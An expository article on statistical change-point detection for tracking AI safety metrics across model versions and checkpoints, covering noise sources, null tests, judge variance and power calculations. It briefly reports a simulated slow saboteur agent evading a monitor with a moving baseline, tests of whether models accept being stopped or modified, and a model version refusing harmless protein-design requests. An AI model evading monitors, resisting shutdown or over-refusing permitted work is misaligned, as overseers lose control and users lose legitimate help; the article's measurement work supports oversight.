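# Change-point detection for shifts in AI safety metrics across model versions and checkpoints

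## What the data look like and what counts as a shift

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics used to decide whether the behaviour of a series of measurements changed, and to estimate when and by how much. Factories were early users, because a machine that slips out of adjustment spoils goods until somebody notices, and the methods have since spread to medicine, hydrology and finance.

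AI safety metrics come from tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text in reply to a written request (a prompt). Developers retrain and replace these models often, and they and outside evaluators run much the same safety tests on each replacement. Eventually a score is worse than the earlier ones, and somebody has to decide whether the model became more dangerous or the score got worse by chance. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats this as a classical change-point problem. A monitored score follows one distribution, F₀, up to an unknown time κ and another, F₁, afterwards. The analyst wants an alarm soon after κ and few alarms before it.

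Suppose a developer puts the same 500 prompts, each an attempt to obtain something harmful, to every version of its model. A judge, meaning the person or second model that labels the replies, marks each one safe or unsafe. Four successive versions produce 10, 11, 9 and 20 unsafe replies, or 2.0%, 2.2%, 1.8% and 4.0%. (The example is invented, and every number computed from it is illustration.)

The percentages are values of a safety metric, a measured quantity meant to track risk. Each one estimates a risk parameter, the true rate, which nobody observes. In the example, the risk parameter is 2% for the first three versions and 4% for the fourth, so the change-point lies between the third and the fourth. The developer compares the fourth version with a baseline formed by the first three, which together gave 30 unsafe replies out of 1,500. The metric can also change when the risk parameter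 doesn't, for instance when somebody rewrites the labelling rule.

### Four kinds of series

The most familiar series has one point per version, where a version is any released or deployed model that differs from the one before it, even if its name stayed the same. Each point is the score on a whole set of prompts, and a series seldom has more than a handful of points. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) put 400 harmful requests from a public collection once each to four generations of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. The judge found 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% of the replies harmful, or roughly 21, 21, 45 and 18 replies. Four hundred replies give a decent idea of how Gemma 3 handles those requests, but they don't show how much one Gemma generation ordinarily differs from the next. Mitra accordingly says that four points are too few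 to distinguish a curve from noise.

Comparing only two versions can miss changes that happen between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between how often models write working code and how often they write secure code. With 50 attempts per task, the gap widened midway through the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot series, but comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have shown it narrowing.

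Checkpoints, the saved states of one model during a training run, give longer series than Mitra's four points. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, fine-tuned small open models on narrow material such as risky financial advice. Every 10 training steps, they measured the share of usable replies that a judge model rated as clearly misaligned. Each run had 13 checkpoints, so the 36 test runs gave 468 in total. Outside safety, *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) scored each checkpoint on 1,000 pairs of sentences per grammatical category and ran change-point software over the resulting curves. Because each checkpoint is a further-trained version of the one before it, neighbouring scores resemble each other, and methods that assume independent observations will overstate the evidence.

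A third kind comes from repeatedly testing a model served under a fixed name. Most customers reach a model through an API, an interface for sending it requests from their software, and cannot see what runs at the other end. Providers may swap the hardware, compress the model to save money, patch it against a new attack or edit its standing instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three occasions in 2025 on which altered instructions reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X; xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and gathered over 1.7 million responses, about 9,000 per endpoint. Each observation is a single reply, and thousands are cheap to collect because each request asks for only one token (a word or piece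 of a word). Their statistic reacts to any change in the served model and does not measure safety. To build a safety series of this kind, a developer would have to keep rerunning something like the 500 prompts, which would cost much more.

The last kind of data is incidents in use. Each observation is the number of harmful events that users report or monitors flag in a day or week, so a year yields between about 50 and a few hundred points, many of them zero if incidents are rare. The count is hard to interpret without the number of conversations in the same period, because doubling the traffic should roughly double the incidents even if the rate is unchanged. Xie uses a finer unit and scores each completed interaction (the prompt, the response and any feedback that followed). This series quickly reaches thousands of points, but the prompts depend on what people happen to ask that week, so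 a rise may come from a change in the users' requests rather than in the model.

### Jumps, slopes, spread and subsets

The step from 2% to 4% is a jump in level, which is what most classical methods look for. A risk parameter can also climb slowly, say through 2.0%, 2.4%, 2.8% and 3.2%, with no single step large enough to cause alarm. In that case, the slope has changed. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) handles gradual movement by testing whether local averages differ from the long-term average of the past by more than a set threshold. In one of its examples, global temperature, the threshold is the Paris Agreement's 1.5 degrees.

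The spread of scores can change while the average stays the same. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) ran 14 conversation scenarios five times each on three OpenAI models, 210 conversations in all, and tested separately whether the models differed in how consistent their scores were. Consistency matters because a person in distress has one conversation, and a good average doesn't help them if that conversation goes badly. In the running example, a model that fails the same 10 of 500 prompts on every run has a 2% failure rate, and so does a model that fails each of the 500 prompts once in fifty tries. The second model is more vulnerable to an attacker who can retry a prompt.

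Some shifts affect only certain prompts, and an average can hide or misrepresent them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 protein-design requests, five times each. A third of the requests concerned harmless human proteins, a third more hazardous organisms, and a third dangerous agents and toxins. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both refused 75.0% of the time, and Opus 4.7 refused 90.9%. With Opus 4.7, 23 requests went from mostly answered to mostly refused and none went the other way, but 21 of the 23 concerned harmless human proteins. All three versions refused every request about dangerous agents and toxins, so the higher average does not reflect added safety on those requests.

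Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found the reverse, with many questions changing while the average barely moved. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two small models from Meta, accuracy on 2,000 exam questions rose from 37.0% to 38.6%. With ten samples per question, about 11% of the questions improved by more than measurement error and about 10% got worse. This was a capability test, and safety prompts may not change at the same rate, but a small net gain on them could also reflect a slight improvement everywhere, a large improvement on a few items, or large gains and losses that nearly cancel.

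*RADE* (2026) offers a simple statistic for such hidden movement, the probability that two consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here x is a request drawn from the test set and gₜ(x) is version t's outcome for it, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. In the running example the outcomes are safe and unsafe. The metric rises from 1.8% to 4.0%, but D depends on how many prompts both versions failed. If the nine prompts that the third version failed are among the 20 that the fourth version failed, 11 outcomes differ and D is 2.2%. If no prompt is in both sets, 29 differ and D is 5.8%. *RADE* notes that a D above zero is not in itself a failure, since an update may improve outcomes, and that D misses any change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. Models usually generate text partly at random, so even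 an unchanged model compared with itself will give a D above zero.

### Looking back and deciding as data arrive

Offline detection searches a whole finished series for the most likely change-point, which suits a completed training run or a review of last year's releases. Online detection means deciding after every new observation whether to raise an alarm. *Detecting relevant changes in the mean of non-stationary processes* (2018) describes the difference as one of emphasis: change-point analysis tests whether a change exists and estimates when it happened, while control charting, which comes from manufacturing, is meant to detect a change as quickly as possible.

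The difference matters in practice for the developer whose four versions gave 10, 11, 9 and 20 unsafe replies. Counts of 19 and 21 from the next two versions would confirm, in retrospect, a shift at the fourth version, but by then that version would have been in use for months.

Detecting a shift sooner means accepting more false alarms. A false alarm is a signal given when the risk parameter has not shifted, and detection delay is the amount of data, or the number of versions, between a shift and the alarm. A stricter rule reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. Suppose the developer raises an alarm whenever a version gives 15 or more unsafe replies, and assume for simplicity that replies are independent. If the true rate of unsafe replies is 2%, about 8% of versions trigger the alarm by chance. If the rate rises to 4%, the first version after the shift triggers it with a probability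 of 90%. Raising the threshold to 20 cuts false alarms to about 0.3% of versions, but it also lowers the probability of detecting the shift at the first bad version to 53%.

| Alarm at | False alarms at a true rate of 2% | Chance of catching the first version at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more unsafe replies | about 1 version in 12 | 90% |
| 20 or more unsafe replies | about 1 version in 320 | 53% |

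*Illustration: 500 independent replies per version.*

Whether one false alarm in 12 is tolerable depends on how often the tests are run. With six releases a year, it means one wasted investigation every two years. Running the battery hourly on a deployed model under the same rule would produce about two false alarms a day.

Monitoring methods also differ in how they limit false alarms. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two schools that have developed with little contact. In statistical process control, which includes factory charts, a false alarm is expected eventually, and the goal is to make the average wait for it long. Sequential testing caps the probability of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however long that lasts.

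### Every new version is a deliberate change

A factory chart is designed for a process that should stay the same, such as a machine filling bottles, where any departure is a fault. A new model, however, is meant to differ from the last one. Across the four Gemma generations that Mitra tested, the models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the third generation was the first to take images as well as text. The hypothesis that nothing changed between such models is therefore known to be false before any test.

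Even modest updates can shift a metric. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had successive versions of several models grade student essays and compared five pairs of neighbouring versions. None of the five passed a test for equivalent agreement in marking. Grading severity shifted in every pair, by 19 to 133 points, becoming harsher in some and more lenient in others. One of the pairs was Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Weidener and colleagues could not tell apart on refusals. An update can therefore shift one metric and leave another unchanged, so a finding of "no change" applies only to the metric tested.

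Large samples make the difficulty worse, because a test of exact equality will detect any difference, however trivial, given enough data. Bastian and colleagues show this with the blood glucose of one volunteer with diabetes, recorded about every five minutes for 50 hours. Four standard monitoring methods all raised an alarm before any reading had left the normal range. The alarms were statistically correct, since glucose does change after meals, but they were useless to the patient.

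The remedy, which *Detecting relevant changes in the mean of non-stationary processes* credits to Dette and Wied (2016), is to test a different hypothesis. Write p₀ for the baseline value of the risk parameter, pₜ for its value at version t and Δ for the largest tolerated change. The null hypothesis becomes

|pₜ − p₀| ≤ Δ

and an alarm means that the data contradict it. With a tolerance of 4 mmol/L, Bastian and colleagues' own method stayed silent through the whole glucose record. A safety team would normally drop the absolute value, since a fall in unsafe replies needs no alarm. With Δ at one percentage point, a rise from 2% to 2.3% is acceptable however many prompts confirm it, and a rise to 4% is not.

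Choosing Δ is a policy decision, not a statistical one, because there is no agreed figure for unsafe replies comparable to the diagnostic ranges that doctors start from or the treaty that climate scientists have. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) leaves the choice to the companies that build products on a model. They write down in advance what breakage they will not accept, run each test item several times at every update and compare the results for each category of risk with preset limits. A single limit for all the tests would be crude. *Relevant change points in high dimensional time series* (2017) gives each component of a series its own threshold, partly because a classical test on many components can reject the hypothesis of no change over a tiny change in just one. A developer could likewise tolerate a smaller change in results on weapons than on copyright.

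The other standard is whether the risk parameter moved more than it usually does between releases. In the running example, the metric moved by 0.2 and 0.4 points and then by 2.2. The last change stands out, though two earlier changes are little evidence of what is usual. The two standards can give different answers. In Mitra's series, the metric stayed level, then rose by about six points, then fell by almost seven. If swings of that size prove normal for the model family, another six-point rise would be unsurprising but could still be unacceptable.

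Both yardsticks need a baseline, and deliberate change complicates that choice too. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that learn from one another. A fixed baseline flagged legitimate learning as trouble, while a baseline that moved with the recent past missed a sufficiently slow saboteur. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Simple arithmetic shows that the second problem can also arise across model versions. If a developer compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates increases of up to one percentage point, a rise of 0.4 points per version never triggers an alarm, even though it takes the unsafe rate from 2% to 4% in five releases.

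## How much the scores of an unchanged model vary

A developer who runs the same 500 prompts on the same model version twice will rarely count the same number of unsafe replies. A rise from 2.0% to 2.6% is therefore weak evidence that a new version is less safe if the old version's rate varies that much between runs. To measure this variation, the developer can run a null test, which means evaluating an unchanged model as if it were a new version and recording the difference.

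### Random replies

Much of the variation comes from random sampling, which is deliberate. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts and ran each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label over the 20 runs. At temperature 1, changing only the seed changed the label for 13% to 24% of the prompts.

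Labels changed more often for some topics than for others. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable.

### More replies or more prompts

Since prompts differ in how often they get an unsafe reply, a score has two sources of variance even with a perfect judge. Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random from a large pool and collects k replies to each. Write pᵢ for the probability that the model answers prompt i unsafely. The variance of the mean score is then

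Var(mean) = σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (m k)

Here σ_b² is the between-prompt variance, the variance of the pᵢ across the pool. The within-prompt variance, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and measures how much replies to the same prompt vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise and derives the split from the law of total variance. Raising k shrinks only the within-prompt term. Even infinitely many replies to each prompt would leave a variance of σ_b²/m, which only more prompts can reduce.

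Suppose 4% of the prompts in the pool draw an unsafe reply half the time and the rest never do, so the overall rate is 2%. Then σ_b² is 0.0096 and σ_w² is 0.0100. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured rate, for four ways of allocating requests.

| Prompts | Replies to each | Total requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.63 points |
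| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.46 points |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.44 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.20 points |

*Illustration: true unsafe rate of 2%.*

The between-prompt term belongs in the error bar when the developer makes a claim about harmful requests in general, because a different set of 500 prompts would have exposed different weaknesses. If the developer instead compares two versions prompt by prompt on the same 500 prompts, much of the variation due to the choice of prompts cancels.

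Wang compared reply noise with question noise on more than 100,000 pairs of models, using tests of mathematics, programming and other skills. Reply noise was usually larger in these paired comparisons, so averaging several replies helped. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two models that solve about half the tasks must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance if the analyst ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaged replies lowers it to 2 to 4. These were capability tests, and averaging can help less on safety tests, because a safe model that fails very few prompts, but fails those every time, has almost no reply noise.

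### Paraphrases and the design effect

Evaluators often enlarge a test set by rewording the requests they already have. *ParaGuard*, the refusal test in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), consists of seed requests with exactly five paraphrases of each. Six replies on one subject carry less information than six replies on six subjects, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next. The design effect is the factor by which this dependence inflates the variance, compared with the same number of independent replies:

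design effect = 1 + (k − 1) ρ

Here k is the number of replies per subject and ρ is the correlation between two replies on the same subject. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, so the variance triples. If the developer in the running example wrote each of the 500 prompts in six ways, the 3,000 replies would give the same precision as 1,000 independent ones. At a 2% unsafe rate, the standard error would be 0.44 points, compared with 0.26 if all 3,000 replies were treated as independent.

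This is the variance formula in another form, where ρ is the between-prompt share of the total variance, so it has the same floor. At a correlation of ρ = 0.4, replies to paraphrases of one request give no more information than 2.5 independent replies, however many paraphrases are used.

In practice ρ is unknown, and a small pilot study estimates it poorly. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of trials that randomise whole groups, in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate ρ well enough to plan the main trial. It also warns that the standard corrections for clustering give standard errors that are too small when there are few clusters. Test sets for language models often have few clusters because they draw their problems from only two to ten sources.

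### The wording of the request

The design effect assumes that paraphrases are interchangeable draws, but a change of wording can also raise or lower the whole score. Weidener and colleagues tested this by sending 36 of their protein-design requests to five models under four system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). The gap between a model's highest and lowest refusal rates was at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and between 26.7 and 86.7 points for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro.

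Those larger numbers overstate the effect of rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. Most of the change occurred under a system prompt with explicit safety restrictions, and a model that refuses more under such a prompt is following its instructions. But a developer who edits the system prompt between two versions could easily mistake the effect of the edit for a change in the model.

Rewording the requests themselves may also slightly change what they ask for. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) makes its paraphrases by machine-translating each request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. Translation software doesn't refuse harmful text, as a chatbot might. A judge model then checks whether each paraphrase keeps the original intent, and every model under test receives the same wordings. A developer tracking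 versions would likewise want to reuse one set of paraphrases, because writing new ones for each release would add noise.

### The judge

An unchanged model's score also varies with the instructions given to the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with one reply per model to each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same replies under 12 different sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1.

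Some of the 12 prompts told the judge to assess a reply claim by claim, and some gave it the role of an expert. Neither choice made much difference on average. Rewording the prompt while keeping the same structure and role changed the harmful rate by up to 20.1 points. Much of this change came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show which wording gives the right results.

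Keeping the judge and its instructions fixed across a series of versions removes the jumps that changing them would cause, but the level of the scores remains uncertain.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds a term for the judges to the variance formula. If J judges score every reply, the term is σ_J²/J, where σ_J² measures how much the judges' average scores differ. Adding prompts does not reduce this term. If an analyst uses one judge and leaves the term out, the error bar keeps shrinking as prompts are added, even though the uncertainty from relying on that judge remains.

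Messing showed this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. Three judge models scored each comparison under five wordings of the instructions. Messing then computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording, and checked how often they contained the average over all judges and wordings. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time.

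Messing analysed 141 replies to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, while the wording of the judge's instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. This seems to contradict Zhang, but a likely explanation is the interaction between wording and judge, which accounted for another 12.4%. If a rewording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, its effect averages out over a panel, but it would appear in full in Zhang's results, which came from a single judge.

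Across Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error on the safety set by about half, at nine times the original cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeated judgments would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

A developer comparing versions may not need the full correction. If a judge is too strict by the same amount with every version, the error cancels when one version's score is subtracted from another's. It doesn't cancel if the judge scores the new version's writing style more strictly, and Messing's statistical model has no term for a judge that treats two models' replies differently. The corrected standard errors are therefore too wide for some comparisons between versions, and for others they omit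 this difference in strictness, which is the most important error.

### The server

Greedy decoding doesn't make a model fully repeatable. In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label over five runs at temperature 0. The judge caused some of those changes, including at least 9 of the 81 in one model.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested what causes the rest. They were studying which problems a model gains and loses the ability to solve during self-training, in which it learns from its own answers. They ran a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through the same evaluation as the models in training. Any gain or loss in the frozen copy had to be an artefact.

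Researchers gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, taking one greedy reply to each problem per run. In the second run, the model failed 9 problems it had solved in the first and solved 6 it had failed, so 7.5% of the verdicts changed. If the model had been trained between the runs, the training would have appeared to remove more ability than it added. When the researchers repeated the comparison two more times, 8.0% and 4.5% of the verdicts changed.

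The main cause was batching. A server handles many requests at once, and the size and make-up of the group affect the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can change the last decimal place. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may differ. For one geometry problem, the two replies were identical for the first 1,523 characters and then differed, with one reaching the correct answer of 180 degrees and the other reaching 120.

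To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues compared runs that had 64 requests in progress at once with runs that sent requests one at a time. Changed verdicts fell from 16 of 200 (8%) to 4 of 200 (2%). Customers can't control the remaining 2%, because the provider may batch their requests with other people's.

Repeated sampling produces fewer false changes than careful greedy decoding. Xu and colleagues drew 128 replies per problem from a frozen model and recorded a change only if the success rate moved clearly across 50%. One problem went from solved to unsolved, and none went the other way. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, mostly of medium difficulty, 18.9% switched between solved and unsolved under greedy decoding, compared with 0.8% under repeated sampling.

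### The training run

Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Xu and colleagues trained the model three times on answers that agreed with its own majority vote, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the same 175 problems changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

Retesting a finished model cannot reveal how much its scores depend on the training seed. A developer who blames new training data for a worse safety score may therefore be seeing the effect of an unlucky seed. Variation between seeds also makes the usual error bars too narrow for claims about a training method. For the ratio of problems lost to problems gained, resampling the problems of a single run gave an interval from 0.46 to 0.79, while the ratios for the three seeds ranged from 0.55 to 1.53.

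### A fall in refusals that did not repeat

Xu and colleagues also checked whether self-training makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On an initial set of 10 prompts, the refusal rate of a model trained on its own correct solutions fell by 10 points. This would have seemed to confirm earlier studies, which had reported that such training erodes safety, but the rate did not fall steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint, which suggested noise.

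They then used 50 mild requests on nine subjects, including fraud, violence and self-harm, and sampled four replies to each. They ran this larger probe three times on the same stored checkpoints from two self-training methods. They did not retrain the models between runs, so any differences between runs can come only from measurement.

| Model trained on | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
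| its own correct solutions | −0.050 | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| its own majority answers | −0.015 | −0.115 | −0.005 |

*Change in the refusal rate after training, with 50 prompts, from Xu and colleagues. A change of −0.010 is a fall of one percentage point.*

The 10-point fall for the model trained on correct solutions disappeared. For the model trained on majority answers, the second run showed a drop of 11.5 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 19.6. The runs before and after it showed almost no change, but a team that had run the probe only that second time would have had a statistically significant safety finding.

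Treating the 200 replies as independent would have understated the standard error, giving 3.2 to 3.5 points. The four replies to each prompt resemble each other, and the measured design effect was 1.8 to 2.8, which by the formula above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.6. The corrected standard error was 4.4 to 5.7 points. With 50 prompts, the smallest change the probe could detect with 80% probability was about 11 points, roughly the size of the change in question.

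Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that any change is smaller than about 11 points, which is compatible with either no effect or one large enough to matter. They would need several times as many prompts to narrow this range, because more replies to the same 50 would not reduce the variance between prompts. Their scoring rule also limits the result, because it counted a reply as a refusal only if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 400 characters. A model that had switched to polite evasion would have scored as compliant.

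### One null test per metric, and more than one run

A null test measures noise only from the sources it varies. Rerunning the 500 prompts on one version measures the combined noise from random replies, server effects and any inconsistency in the judge. To measure the effect of prompt wording, the developer also has to reword the prompts. Measuring the effect of the training seed would require a second training run, which few developers can afford for a large model.

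The result also depends on the statistic. Suppose that 20 of the developer's 500 prompts draw an unsafe reply half the time and the rest never do. Between two runs of this unchanged model, about ten prompts will change outcome, so D, the share of prompts with a changed outcome, averages 2%. The unsafe rate, meanwhile, will typically move by about 0.6 points. A D of 2% between two versions would then be ordinary noise, whereas a rise of two points in the unsafe rate would be very unusual. (These figures are illustration.)

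A single run of the null test can understate or overstate how much the scores vary. In the same illustration, about one null test in eight shows no difference in the number of unsafe replies, and about one in twelve shows a difference of six or more.

Xu and colleagues found this variation in a statistic meant to capture new abilities. It takes the problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts before training and counts how many it solves afterwards. To screen out lucky hits, they tried requiring at least two correct answers per problem. One comparison of the frozen model with itself then gave 0 out of 25. But they had evaluated the untrained model afresh at the start of each training experiment, which gave them 11 evaluations and 110 ordered pairs. The false rate was 5.8% over all the pairs and 13.6% in the worst pair. One self-training method had scored 4.8%, which would look like a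 small gain if the false rate were zero but is less than the 5.8% measured without any training.

They also found that using only four of the 11 evaluations could have given an estimated false rate anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four, and that it took nine to bring every estimate within two points of the final value. Other metrics will need different numbers of repeats, so each needs its own null test, repeated often enough to show how much the null results vary. Collecting the data need not take much extra work, because a developer can build up null comparisons by keeping the results whenever somebody reruns an old version.

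## How much data a comparison of two versions needs

With 500 replies from each of two versions, the developer in the running example has slightly less than an even chance of detecting that the unsafe rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. (All numbers about this developer are illustrative.) A test's power is the probability that it detects a real shift of a given size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating power in advance, since a test that cannot detect the shift of interest may not be worth running.

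### Power and the minimum detectable shift

A two-sided test at the 5% level signals a shift when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time even if the model hasn't changed. If the true shift is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test detects it only half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For 80% power, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable shift at 80% power is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

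Suppose each version gives n independent replies, with true unsafe rates p₀ and p₁. The standard error of the difference is √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n). Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of replies needed from each version:

n = 7.85 [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For rates of 2% and 4%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 1,140. If the replies come from paraphrases and the design effect is 3, the developer needs about 3,400 replies per version. With six wordings of each request, that is roughly 570 different requests.

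| Old rate | New rate | Independent replies per version | With a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,050 | 12,200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 | 6,900 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 | 11,500 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 3,400 |
| 2% | 6% | 370 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 | 11,500 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 590 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 | 29,400 |

*Illustration: 80% power, two-sided test at the 5% level, rounded.*

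Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% takes more than three times as many replies as detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. The same relative increase also takes more replies to detect when failures are rarer. Detecting a doubling takes 200 replies when the rate starts at 10% and 2,320 when it starts at 1%.

The 80% is a convention, and it means missing one real shift in five. A developer who is more worried about missed shifts than false alarms could choose 95% power, but detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would then take about 1,880 replies instead of 1,140. Using all three earlier versions as the baseline improves detection without collecting more replies. With 1,500 old replies and 500 new ones, the chance of detecting the rise to 4% goes from 46% to around 60%, provided the three earlier versions had the same unsafe rate.

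A test with low power also exaggerates the shifts it does find. With 500 replies per version, the measured difference must reach about 2.1 points to be significant, so most significant results will overstate a true rise of 2 points.

### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

The formula above treats the two sets of replies as unrelated. If both versions answer the same prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt and ignore every prompt on which they agree. Each remaining prompt counts as +1 if only the new version failed it and −1 if only the old one did. Write D, as before, for the share of prompts on which the outcomes differ, and δ for the shift p₁ − p₀. The variance of the score per prompt is D − δ², so the number of prompts needed is

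n = 7.85 (D − δ²) / δ²

If the versions disagree on 3% of prompts (D = 3%) and the unsafe rate rises by 2 points, n is about 580, half the unpaired figure of 1,140. If the two versions' failures were statistically independent, D would be about 5.8% and n would again be 1,140.

When there are few disagreements, an exact version of this test is easy to do by hand. The test is named after the statistician McNemar, who published the original in 1947. If the new version is no worse, each prompt whose result changed is as likely to have got better as worse, like a fair coin toss. The third and fourth versions in the running example failed 9 and 20 prompts, and the same headline rates can give different test results depending on which prompts failed. If the 9 are all among the 20, then 11 prompts changed and all 11 got worse. A split that lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about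 once in 1,000 times. If no prompt is in both sets, 20 got worse and 9 got better, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

The minimum detectable shift varies between pairs of models because D does. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, reports the minimum detectable shift separately for each comparison. In that study, a gain of 3.0 points between two systems that rarely disagreed was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points between systems that disagreed often.

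Random replies limit the saving, because they make even an unchanged model disagree with itself. Miller's general formula separates this noise from real change:

n = 7.85 (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

K is the number of replies per prompt, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two versions' within-prompt variances. The remaining term, ω², is the variance across prompts of the true change in the probability of an unsafe reply. Suppose 4% of prompts draw an unsafe reply from the old version half the time, and the new version responds the same way to those prompts and to another 4%. With one reply per prompt, the developer needs about 780 prompts. With ten replies per prompt, the developer needs only about 250 prompts, but 2,500 replies per version instead of 780. Repeated sampling is therefore useful when prompts are scarce and replies are easy to generate.

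In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one reply per question, or 7.5 points with ten. In another, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Both examples assume that the questions vary widely in difficulty, as in a capability test, but the running example needs a similar number of questions to detect its 2-point rise.

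### What one safety battery could detect

Few safety evaluations state how small a shift they can detect. Kaplan (2026) built one to address that question in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a single-author preprint covering two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan fine-tuned both models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to create shifts that the evaluation should detect.

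One set of 30 questions tests whether the model turns down resources or access that its task does not require. Another set of 30 tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question appears in six paraphrases, for a total of 180 prompts per set. A third set consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, without paraphrases. Every configuration, meaning a model with a particular fine-tuning and settings, answered every prompt twice. Kaplan computed the intervals by resampling whole questions, so that six paraphrases of one question were not counted as six independent pieces of evidence.

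The two sets of answers from each configuration served as a null test. Across 40 configurations, the two scores on the resources questions typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. It excluded zero once for the questions on being stopped and never for the harmful requests. The error bars were about the right width for the noise between repeated sets of answers.

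The same unmodified model gave readings up to about 3 points apart when run on different rented servers. Some of Kaplan's comparisons were between models on different servers, so the hardware could have contributed to the differences. A developer who tests each release on whatever hardware is free would have the same problem.

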